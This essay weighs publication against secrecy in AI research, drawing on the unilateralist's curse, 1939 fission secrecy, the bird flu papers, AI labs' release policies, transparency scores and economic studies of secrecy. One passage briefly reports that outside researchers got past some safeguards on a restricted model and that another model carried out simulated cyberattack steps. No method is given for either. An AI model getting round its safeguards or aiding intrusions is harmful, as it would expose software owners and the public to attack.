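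Whether a publication helps a group depends on what the group could do without it. It makes little difference to a group that would soon have made the discovery itself, or to one that couldn't use it. Shevlane and Dafoe place the groups in between in a "Goldilocks zone". A new scientific insight may help a strong team that would otherwise have missed it. Code is more useful to weaker teams, and model weights are more useful to teams that can't afford to train the model themselves. Those defending against misuse are sometimes large technology companies, which employ many AI researchers and may not need the publication.

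Researchers often defend publishing a result by saying that another group will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should set this argument aside and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That is the right question for a body that sets rules for everyone, but a laboratory deciding alone can't assume that others will follow its example. If a rival publishes the following week, the laboratory loses the credit without having protected anyone.

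Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse "in a significant fraction of cases". They compared examples rather than counting cases of harm, and deliberately left out the other benefits of publication. Their contrast with software fits some newer models less well. When a model finds flaws in programs, defenders can fix them, so giving defenders the model first might favour defence if they finish the fixes before attackers get a comparable model.

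### One publisher is enough

Suppose that five groups have independently made the same dangerous discovery. Each wants to do what is best for everyone, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the result safe to publish. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one group publishes, which makes the result public even if the others withhold it. With twenty groups, the chance rises to 88%.

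*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) named this problem and gave the general formula. If *N* groups each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The problem arises even when nobody is selfish or biased, because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic, and the most optimistic of many people is likely to be too optimistic.

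The formula holds only if the groups make their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same expert, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance of publication stays at 10%. Real laboratories read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so the true chance probably lies between 10% and 41%.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone. The groups might start by comparing their reasons, although discussing a dangerous result can itself spread it. A group that can't consult the others could ask whether it would still publish if it knew that everyone else had decided against it. Or all the groups could defer to a law or a vote. If the five groups in the example followed a majority, they would publish the dangerous result less than 1% of the time.

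Requiring unanimous consent to publish creates the opposite problem. Suppose five groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe result dangerous. If any group can veto publication, there is a 41% chance that the result will be withheld. So the unilateralist's curse supports making decisions collectively, but those decisions need not favor secrecy.

History also gives reason for doubt. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that in the later version of their argument, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg themselves conceded that history does not bear out their principle. That is a serious problem for a rule meant to improve decisions in practice. But the historical evidence is hard to read, since disasters that someone prevented by keeping quiet leave little trace.

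In the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy let a small elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny. More than thirty years later, Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether the magazine had been wrong.

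### The physicists of 1939 and 1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, years before anyone knew how to produce one. Bostrom cited him as a sign that other physicists could have foreseen the dangers of their work much earlier. In January 1939, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence from Berlin that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released enough neutrons to split further atoms, a chain reaction would follow, and it might be possible to build a bomb.

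Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris on 2 February to suggest that physicists might withhold results on this question. No government had asked him to. Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, *Restricted Data* (2021), describes the effort as self-censorship that scientists began.

Joliot-Curie's group reported in March that splitting uranium releases neutrons. The New York physicists had similar measurements but held them back, and a colleague of Szilard's cabled Paris with a fuller proposal to withhold such results. Joliot-Curie replied that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported related work. After he refused, the New York physicists published too. On 22 April his group announced its estimate that each split released about 3.5 neutrons. The estimate was too high, but it left little doubt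 that a chain reaction was possible. At about the same time, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to the German authorities about the uses of uranium.

This closely resembles the unilateralist's curse. Joliot-Curie did not want to arm Hitler, but his decision was enough to end everyone else's restraint. His decision may not have changed much in Germany, where fission was discovered and physicists could have worked out the implications themselves. Katja Grace's case study, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), credits Szilard with only limited success in persuading other physicists to keep their discoveries secret.

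Leo Szilard had more success in keeping results secret in 1940. He and Enrico Fermi found that pure graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor, where it would slow neutrons down so that they split more uranium. Fermi disliked secrecy, but they did not publish the measurements. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite early in 1941 and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample was impure. The German project relied instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly attacked.

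Szilard's silence may have delayed the German reactor, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the reason Hitler never got the bomb. Publishing the American figure for graphite would certainly have given the Germans reason to doubt Bothe's result. But Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, recognised the problem of impurities, and the army still preferred heavy water because sufficiently pure graphite looked too expensive. Germany also never attempted anything on the industrial scale of the American project.

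During 1940 American journals began sending papers on fission to a committee that could delay publication. This made secrecy much more effective, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing research on fission. He guessed why and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start work on a bomb. Soviet spies had already reported on British research, so Flerov's letter wasn't Stalin's only warning.

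Szilard had advantages that an AI researcher trying to copy him would lack. Only a few laboratories could do the important experiments, many of the physicists knew one another, and a war soon gave them a reason to cooperate. Even a country that learned their secrets needed huge factories to make a bomb. Far more people work on AI, often for competing companies, so silence is harder to organise and less likely to last.

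### The bird flu papers

Biologists had already tried a milder form of restriction. Bostrom and colleagues recount that a group of journals agreed in the early 2000s to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse. The agreement followed two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons.

By 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads in people. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. That December, a committee that advised the US government recommended publishing the teams' conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

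By then Fouchier had described his work at a conference, and newspapers around the world were soon discussing it. In Bostrom's terms, redacting the papers would have reduced the data hazard, but the idea was already public and the dispute was drawing attention to it. Redaction would also have kept useful details from defenders. Health officials monitoring bird flu wanted to know which mutations to look for, and vaccine developers could use the same information. The benefit of sharing it was real but uncertain, because defending against a virus takes much longer than fixing a program.

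One compromise was to give the full papers only to people who needed them, but nobody had a workable way to choose the recipients or stop them from passing the details on. Partly for that reason, a meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. The American committee reviewed revised manuscripts in March and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in full in May 2012. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had made him get an export licence before sending it to the journal.

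## Safety secrecy and commercial secrecy in the laboratories

The committee that wanted to redact the bird flu papers had no commercial reason to do so. An AI company that withholds a training method also keeps it from competitors, so it profits from its caution. Outsiders can't tell from the company's silence whether it acted for safety, for profit or for both. The company's explanation doesn't resolve the question, because a company protecting a trade secret would prefer to cite safety.

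The two motives should still lead to different behaviour in some respects that outsiders can check:

1. Is the withheld item the dangerous one? A criminal could use a model that finds flaws in software. The number of chips that trained it would be useless to him, though a competitor would like to know.
2. Do outside evaluators see it? A company worried about misuse can show the item to people who will neither misuse it nor compete with it.
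3. Does the restriction end when the danger does? A commercial restriction is more likely to end when the secret loses its value.
4. Does the restriction cost the company anything? Turning away paying customers is better evidence of concern than keeping quiet about something the company would never have sold.

Bostrom's argument about races makes it hard to decide which information is dangerous to publish. If the danger is that rivals will catch up and the leader will then skimp on precautions, publishing any useful training method is dangerous, and every trade secret is also a safety secret. A company that relies on this argument should at least be able to point to precautions that its lead gave it time to take.

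Outside evaluation is weak evidence if the company picks the evaluators and they fear losing access. For this reason, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to help decide who gets early access. Publicity may also make up for what a company loses by holding back. Even good answers to all four questions show only that safety would have been a sufficient reason for the silence, and the company may have had another.

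### OpenAI's promise and its early emails

OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world, but it did not promise to publish everything.

Three weeks later, on 2 January 2016, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, emailed Elon Musk, Altman and Brockman about an article on the danger of AI improving very suddenly. He summarised the article as arguing that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. Sutskever thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup".

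The public learned of this exchange eight years later, after Musk sued OpenAI, complaining that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI (2024) replied with a post that quoted the emails to show that he had agreed to less openness. The post left out the end of Sutskever's sentence, which the technology site VentureBeat printed. In it, he called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" for the time being, "for recruitment purposes".

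The email is good evidence that OpenAI's safety argument for secrecy was sincere at first, since Sutskever made it in private and before the company had a product to protect. It is also evidence that OpenAI's early openness was partly self-interested, though a reader of the founding announcement would have attributed it to public spirit.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI gave only safety and security as reasons to publish less. It was still publishing most of its research then. But it also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence what AGI did to society. If staying ahead is a safety measure, anything that helps a rival is a danger, and outsiders can't tell from what the company withholds whether its motive is safety or commercial advantage.

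OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Keeping the promise would be a major sacrifice and strong evidence of a safety motive, but OpenAI would first have to accept a claim about how soon the other project would build AGI.

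### GPT-2

The economist Björkegren (2026) recounts in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that OpenAI released its first language model, GPT-1, with both code and weights. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced the next one, GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. The company withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, which came from 8 million web pages, because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It did publish a technical paper and a smaller model with about a twelfth as many weights.

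*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the next nine months from inside the project. OpenAI released a model with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. The company used what it learned from each release to decide about releasing the next. It also gave four research institutions access to larger versions. Cornell studied how easily machine-written disinformation fooled people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting text it had written.

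OpenAI also watched online forums where people organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues reported "minimal evidence of misuse so far". Some forum users had discussed misusing GPT-2, but they seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion. If so, the warning was a small attention hazard. They acknowledged that watching forums would not reveal what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

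GPT-2 was not hard to reproduce. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated it and planned to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By November OpenAI accepted that withholding GPT-2 would no longer stop anyone determined to have such a model.

OpenAI's restriction on GPT-2 does well on three of the four questions. OpenAI withheld the full model, which a spammer would have wanted, let outside researchers study it, and later lifted the restriction. It is less clear that OpenAI lifted it because the danger had passed, since the replications would have made further delay pointless anyway.

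OpenAI lost little by restricting GPT-2, which it was not selling, and the announcement brought it a great deal of attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described a flurry of news stories about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discussed the accusation that the company was trying to generate hype. In the announcement, OpenAI also invited readers to apply for jobs, and a month later it set up a profit-making arm to raise more money. All this is consistent with the accusation, but a laboratory that was sincerely worried would also need staff and money.

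The EFF, an American digital rights group, criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. This criticism did not depend on OpenAI's motives or on whether it was right to withhold the model. VentureBeat pointed out that outsiders could not fully verify or replicate the results. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been easier to produce and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth.

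In the principles he published in April 2026, Altman called the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" in retrospect. He added that the fear had led OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successive models so that society can adapt to each. His verdict is a reason to be careful with a developer's first estimate of how dangerous its own model is. It doesn't make the delay unreasonable, because OpenAI admitted at the time that it wasn't sure the decision was right.

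### GPT-4 and Google's change of policy

From GPT-3 onwards, OpenAI withheld the weights of its main models and the details of how it trained them. Its technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, gave no information about the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that month that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change.

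The withheld details would have helped a company with enough money to train a similar model, but not a fraudster who could already use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. The safety case for withholding them therefore depended on Bostrom's worry about races. Before release, OpenAI let more than 50 outside experts look for dangerous behaviour, but they could do this without learning how the model was built. The company also planned to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. OpenAI lost no sales by keeping the details secret, and it still had not published them when it removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, although more capable models with open weights were available by then.

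Björkegren notes that some observers connected the industry's turn to secrecy with its first economically useful models. The timing is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it looks, because a model that can do a clerk's work can also do some of a fraudster's. Models therefore became more valuable and more open to abuse at about the same time, so secrecy for either profit or safety would have begun then.

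Google had less need to justify secrecy on safety grounds. Its researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and other companies made money from it first. In May 2023 The Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, had told his staff in February that the company would share papers only after it had turned the work into products. Safety does not explain this condition, since turning a dangerous method into a product does not make it safe to publish.

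### The embargo at DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper's seven sources, all current or former DeepMind scientists, said the company wanted to protect its edge in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Generative AI papers that the company considered strategically sensitive had to wait six months for publication (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing.

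Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reported that, according to researchers, DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, as well as work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. It may be right to keep a flaw in a competitor's model secret while the competitor fixes it, but hiding an unflattering comparison of Google's own models doesn't make anyone safer.

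The length of the embargo also suggests a commercial motive. A six-month delay can preserve a commercial lead because techniques go out of date quickly, but it would not make a method that could help someone build a weapon any less dangerous. The evidence comes from unnamed staff, some of whom may have resented the policy. If their account is accurate, though, the embargo looks like ordinary protection of trade secrets and reputation.

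Google may have lost some of its researchers because of its tighter publication rules. Zeki Data, a company that tracks the movement of technical staff, gave Nolan figures on research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies. DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 it made 49% of all such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter rules.

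The embargo and the departures coincide only loosely in time. The hiring ratio was already at its high point two years before the embargo became public, and Zeki compared periods rather than asking people why they left. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons, including rivals' cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. Of those who left during the latest twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Neither company publishes the training methods behind its main models, so freedom to publish can hardly have been the main attraction.

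Even if the embargo did drive researchers away, their departure would be weak evidence about DeepMind's motive, because companies make many sacrifices to protect trade secrets. A sacrifice is evidence of concern for safety only when a company interested purely in profit would not have made it.

### Is "too dangerous to release" marketing?

In spring 2026 Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees, restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted partners. According to Sherwood News, the company had warned that the model was rapidly finding thousands of flaws in widely used software. Critics revived the 2019 accusation that calling a model too dangerous to release is a way of selling it.

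That accusation could mean that Anthropic exaggerated what the model could do, or that the danger was real but the company restricted the model mainly for commercial reasons. Independent tests can settle whether the model was as capable as Anthropic said, but they cannot establish why the company restricted it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had Mythos Preview attempt a simulated 32-step cyberattack. The model completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. The Institute doesn't sell AI models, so it had no product to promote.

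Ten attempts are too few to measure how reliable the capability is, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The results also don't establish that the later version was better. If both versions had the same success rate, a gap of three or more successes would still appear roughly a quarter of the time. The capability was real, but its practical danger remained uncertain, partly because a simulation can't show how often the model would succeed against a company whose staff were watching for intruders.

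Anthropic has a stronger claim to have acted for safety reasons than OpenAI did with GPT-4. An attacker could have used the model Anthropic withheld directly, and a government body tested it. Anthropic's partners had a chance to repair their software before criminals got a comparable model, as a company concerned about misuse would want.

The cost to Anthropic is harder to judge. It gave up whatever the public would have paid for Mythos Preview. But a company short of computing power loses less by turning customers away, and calling one model too powerful for the public is good publicity for the next one it sells. Restricting its most dangerous models evidently did not stop Anthropic from selling a leading one. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone while trusted partners tested a restricted version, Claude Mythos 5. By November a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, led the Artificial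 Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking of AI models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).

Within days of the June release, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models, and the company switched them off for everyone. Sherwood News reported that officials had cited national security and given Anthropic verbal evidence of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Wall Street Journal traced the order to discussions with the chief executive of Amazon, whose researchers said they had evaded some of the restrictions. Anthropic played down the weakness and said the same technique might affect other companies' models.

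This episode counts against the idea that the danger was only a marketing story, because officials were willing to disrupt a large American company over it. But it doesn't show how great the danger was, and the officials gave few public details. Anthropic didn't choose this restriction, so the episode doesn't explain why the company chose the earlier one.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra more narrowly, selling the general model but reserving the strongest cybersecurity functions for trusted testers. The withheld functions matched the danger the company had announced, but OpenAI gave up less revenue than if it had withheld the whole model. PYMNTS reported that in November OpenAI restricted its cybersecurity model to vetted users.

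If safety is the reason for these restrictions, they should loosen once defenders have repaired the flaws or a comparable model is freely available. If a company kept selling access only to favoured customers after that, the commercial explanation would look much stronger. The safety reason also covers only the dangerous functions, so it doesn't justify silence about where a company got its training data.

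### Companies that publish more

Companies have also given away models that competitors would have kept to themselves. Meta announced its Llama model in February 2023, sharing code and training details and offering the weights to approved researchers. Someone leaked the weights a week later. According to Björkegren, Meta at first tried to get the copies taken down, but in July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts an earlier leak at Stability AI. The company planned to publish the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, after a period of offering the model only on its own servers, but they leaked after 12 days.

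The French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek also released models with open weights. DeepSeek went further in September 2025 by publishing a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* on R1, a model trained to reason through problems. Most large developers disclose less. Developers of the notable models that Stanford's annual AI Index tracked in 2025 most often offered access through an API and rarely shared the training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

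Openness, like secrecy, can serve a company's interests. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2024 that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to models wasn't its business. A newcomer's free model may attract users who would never have paid for an unfamiliar one. These companies deserve credit for what others can do with their models, but releasing them doesn't prove that the companies care more about science than secretive ones do.

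Meta has since become less open. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing the safety risks of superintelligence. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark without releasing the weights, though in August it released the weights of another new model, Muse Glimmer. Meta was by then spending heavily on a new AI laboratory and had more to lose by giving its work away. It might keep its strongest models private because they are the most dangerous or because they are the most valuable, and deciding model by model whether to release the weights would be consistent with either motive.

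Developers can also release a model's weights while keeping much of its history secret. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, requires an account of the training data before it will call an AI system open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the required account.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

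Researchers at Stanford and several other universities have been scoring AI companies on their disclosures since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 criteria, with one point for each criterion met. Of the 100 criteria, 34 concern what goes into the company's flagship model, such as data, computing power and energy. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and who can use it, and 36 concern how people use it and what the company does about problems.

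The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Only 30% agreed, down from 74% the year before. For six companies that supplied no initial report, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the researchers gathered public information. They used an AI agent to help find it and checked everything it retrieved. Companies could then clarify their practices.

The average score was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Among companies in both of the last two editions, Amazon fell by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37.

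The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 overstates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added new criteria and made several old ones harder to satisfy. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), which was still reporting the 2025 results in October 2026, rightly advised caution for that reason. The researchers also scored four companies for the first time. These averaged less than 22 points, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49.

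Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model for the 2024 edition, but not for 2025. A low score may also reflect a lack of effort, since companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Wan and colleagues point out that five of the most important developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle of the table. They suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

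Companies that published their models' weights did not always score well. The five companies with open flagship models outscored the other eight on average, but only because IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. Mistral, despite its reputation for open models, was not among the five.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and the models' effects on the economy. Safety concerns explain some of this secrecy. A detailed description of biological training data might help someone make a weapon, and publishing a training budget could intensify a race. But the researchers also asked for simpler facts, such as a model's five largest public datasets, the pay of the people who wrote examples for it, and the amount of water used in its final training run. It is hard to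 see how a criminal could misuse these. Competitors and copyright owners, however, could learn from the list of datasets, and Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a settlement with copyright owners.

DeepSeek scored 32. It had released its model's weights, which anyone could misuse directly, but disclosed comparatively little else. A company that kept secrets mainly for safety would have withheld the weights and disclosed more of the rest.

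## Does secrecy slow research?

When a company hides a training method, whether for safety or for profit, other researchers have to do without it. Secrecy slows research if this makes them produce useful new results more slowly. People who believe that findings are common property can object to secrecy even without such a slowdown, but anyone who claims that it slows research needs evidence.

AI's history can't show whether secrecy slows research, because nobody can compare the same years with and without it. AI improved quickly after the largest companies stopped publishing their methods. It might have improved faster if they had kept publishing, or more slowly if publishing had led investors to put in less money.

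Comparing researchers who use the best work with those who don't is also misleading. Papers that cite leading research are more likely to become hits themselves, but, as the economics site VoxEU pointed out, highly productive scientists may mostly cite one another. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which an outside event such as a war or a new agreement changes access to other people's work for some researchers but not for similar ones. The best natural experiments come from biology, chemistry and wartime engineering, so applying them to AI takes care.

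### Scientists cut off by war

Before the First World War, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication, but in 1917 it took about 500 days. International conferences almost stopped during the war, and afterwards Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its allies until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) used this breakdown in communication to measure what scientists lose when they can't follow the latest work abroad.

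World War I cut some fields off from much more foreign research than others. Germany led the world in biochemistry, and before the war 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from what became the enemy side, compared with 6% for American biologists. Iaria and colleagues made similar comparisons across many countries and fields, following 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. After 1914, scientists who had relied on enemy research published less than those who had relied on research from home. They also produced less research worthy of a Nobel nomination and fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The estimates imply that American biochemists published 33% fewer papers in leading journals, relative to American biologists.

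Losing access to the best work did the most harm. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of papers from enemy countries saw a decline at least twice as large as those who had relied on the top 3%. The more productive half of scientists also lost far more output than the less productive half.

War disrupts science in many other ways, but Iaria and colleagues got similar results when they allowed for each country's war deaths and when they left out chemists, some of whom were developing poison gas. They also considered whether scientists had read enemy papers but refused to cite them, which seems unlikely because citations to enemy papers published before the war did not fall in the same way.

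The war interrupted much more than access to papers, because scientists also lost conferences and personal contacts. Nobody had hidden the German results, but the journals containing them arrived very late. Hiding papers alone would probably cause a loss of less than 33%. It is also puzzling that the affected scientists had not caught up by 1930, four years after the boycott ended. Perhaps a group that falls behind tends to stay behind, but because the gap outlasted the boycott, it may have had another cause.

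### Inventions under secrecy orders

In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the Patent Office to order applicants to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm national defence. The office had issued 11,182 of these orders by June 1945, on inventions in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. An order stopped the applicant from getting a patent or telling anyone about the invention without permission. From 1941, someone who disobeyed could go to prison for two years. The office lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945.

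Gross (2019), in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, examined whether other inventors built less on the secret inventions. Officials had deliberately picked important inventions to keep secret, and these would have attracted more citations anyway. A simple comparison would therefore overstate how much others built on them. Secret inventions each received about 2.6 more citations from later patents than other inventions of the same type and year, and the average patent received 4.6.

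Gross got round this problem by using the fact that the secrecy orders ended at the same time. An inventor who applied in autumn 1940 might have had to keep quiet for five years, while one who applied in spring 1945 had to do so for a few months. He compared each year's secret patents with ordinary patents of the same type and year, then checked whether the difference changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. On average, later patents were 15% more likely to cite a secret patent from 1945 than one from 1940.

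Two checks by Gross make secrecy the most likely explanation for this pattern. If the pattern had instead arisen because officials became more selective during the war and issued late orders only for the best inventions, the original inventors should also have built more on their later inventions. Gross found no such increase. He also found that the year of filing made no difference for applications that officials had considered for secrecy but left open.

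Gross's measure, patent citations, is less convincing than the comparison. The Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, so Gross couldn't see any from before then. Examiners, rather than inventors, supplied most or all of the citations, so a citation shows that a later invention resembled an earlier one, but not that its inventor had learned from it. Gross got similar results by tracing new words from patent titles, a method that doesn't depend on examiners. In a later summary, Gross suggested that the policy may have wiped out "a full generation of follow-on invention", which is a lot to infer from a difference of 15%.

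The orders did keep the inventions secret. Gross found that words that first appeared in secret patents, such as "radar", became much more common in books after 1945, while words from the applications that officials had left open did not. An AI company has less power to enforce secrecy, since it can sue a former employee for describing a training method but can't send them to prison.

### Genes and mice

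Research can also suffer when people may read a result but can't freely use it. For example, Celera released genome data in 2001 but required companies to get a licence to use them commercially. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, even though they knew that the public Human Genome Project would sequence the same genes by 2003 and release the data for free.

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) compared 1,682 genes that Celera had controlled with other genes sequenced in the same year. Between 2001 and 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. By 2009, laboratories were using 3% of the Celera genes in diagnostic tests, compared with 5.4% of the others.

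Part of that gap arose because the public project had sequenced genes with known medical importance first, which left Celera with less promising ones. Williams therefore also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene didn't predict which year it was sequenced. The genes sequenced in 2003 soon attracted as many new papers a year as the others. But several years later, scientists still knew less about their links to diseases and other traits, by roughly the amount one would expect from losing a year's research. Across her tests, Williams estimated that Celera's restrictions had reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

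Such a mild restriction may have had so large an effect partly because negotiating a licence could be risky. A drug company with an idea for a test might have had to tell it to Celera, which was developing tests of its own. Academics were also uncertain about the rules. One scientist told Williams that she didn't know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

The estimate may still overstate the loss to science as a whole. If a laboratory drops a Celera gene and studies an unrestricted one instead, Celera genes get one fewer paper and other genes get one more, so the gap widens by two although the total hasn't changed. Williams acknowledged that some of the effect might come from such switching. Science would still lose something if the abandoned project was better, but the loss would be smaller than the gap.

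Biologists who worked with genetically engineered mice had a similar problem. DuPont held rights over certain types, and in the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health signed agreements that limited the restrictions on academics. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, compared the research that followed from papers on the affected mice and from papers on other mice, before and after the agreements. Williams reports that an earlier version of the study found that citations to the papers on the affected mice rose 20% to 40% relative to the others.

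The 2016 version also shows that freer access brought in new researchers and led to more varied lines of research. A company that keeps a discovery to itself may pursue the use it already has in mind very efficiently but never think of others. Here too, some of the measured increase could come from scientists who switched from one mouse to another. The papers on the mice were already public, so this study concerns permission to use a research tool. In AI the nearest equivalent is a developer that publishes a paper about a model but restricts access to its weights.

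### Does secrecy pay for research?

A company can reply that if it had to share its results, it would never have paid for them. In his Collège de France lectures, *Économie de la science*, Aghion (2016) described an "appropriability view" of openness, which starts from the fact that a line of research earns money only when someone completes the applied stage. If rivals can copy the early work and reach the product first, investors have little reason to fund it. In that case, secrecy prevents some later research but makes the original research possible.

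This argument assumes that rivals could copy the work cheaply, that secrecy would stop them for long enough to matter, and that the company has no other good way to earn back its costs. Patents are the traditional alternative to secrecy. American law has required inventors to describe their inventions in return for protection since 1790. Patents suit AI training methods badly because a rival can use a patented method in its own data centre without the owner finding out. But a developer may also earn money from a large customer base or from more computing power than anyone else has, and it would keep those advantages if it published its methods.

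The study of the First World War has almost no bearing on this question, since university scientists didn't fund their research by keeping it secret. Gross's later findings suggest that inventors respond to lost rewards. Companies that had received many secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting altogether for a time. They may have continued inventing without applying for patents, but that would still have deprived others of their results.

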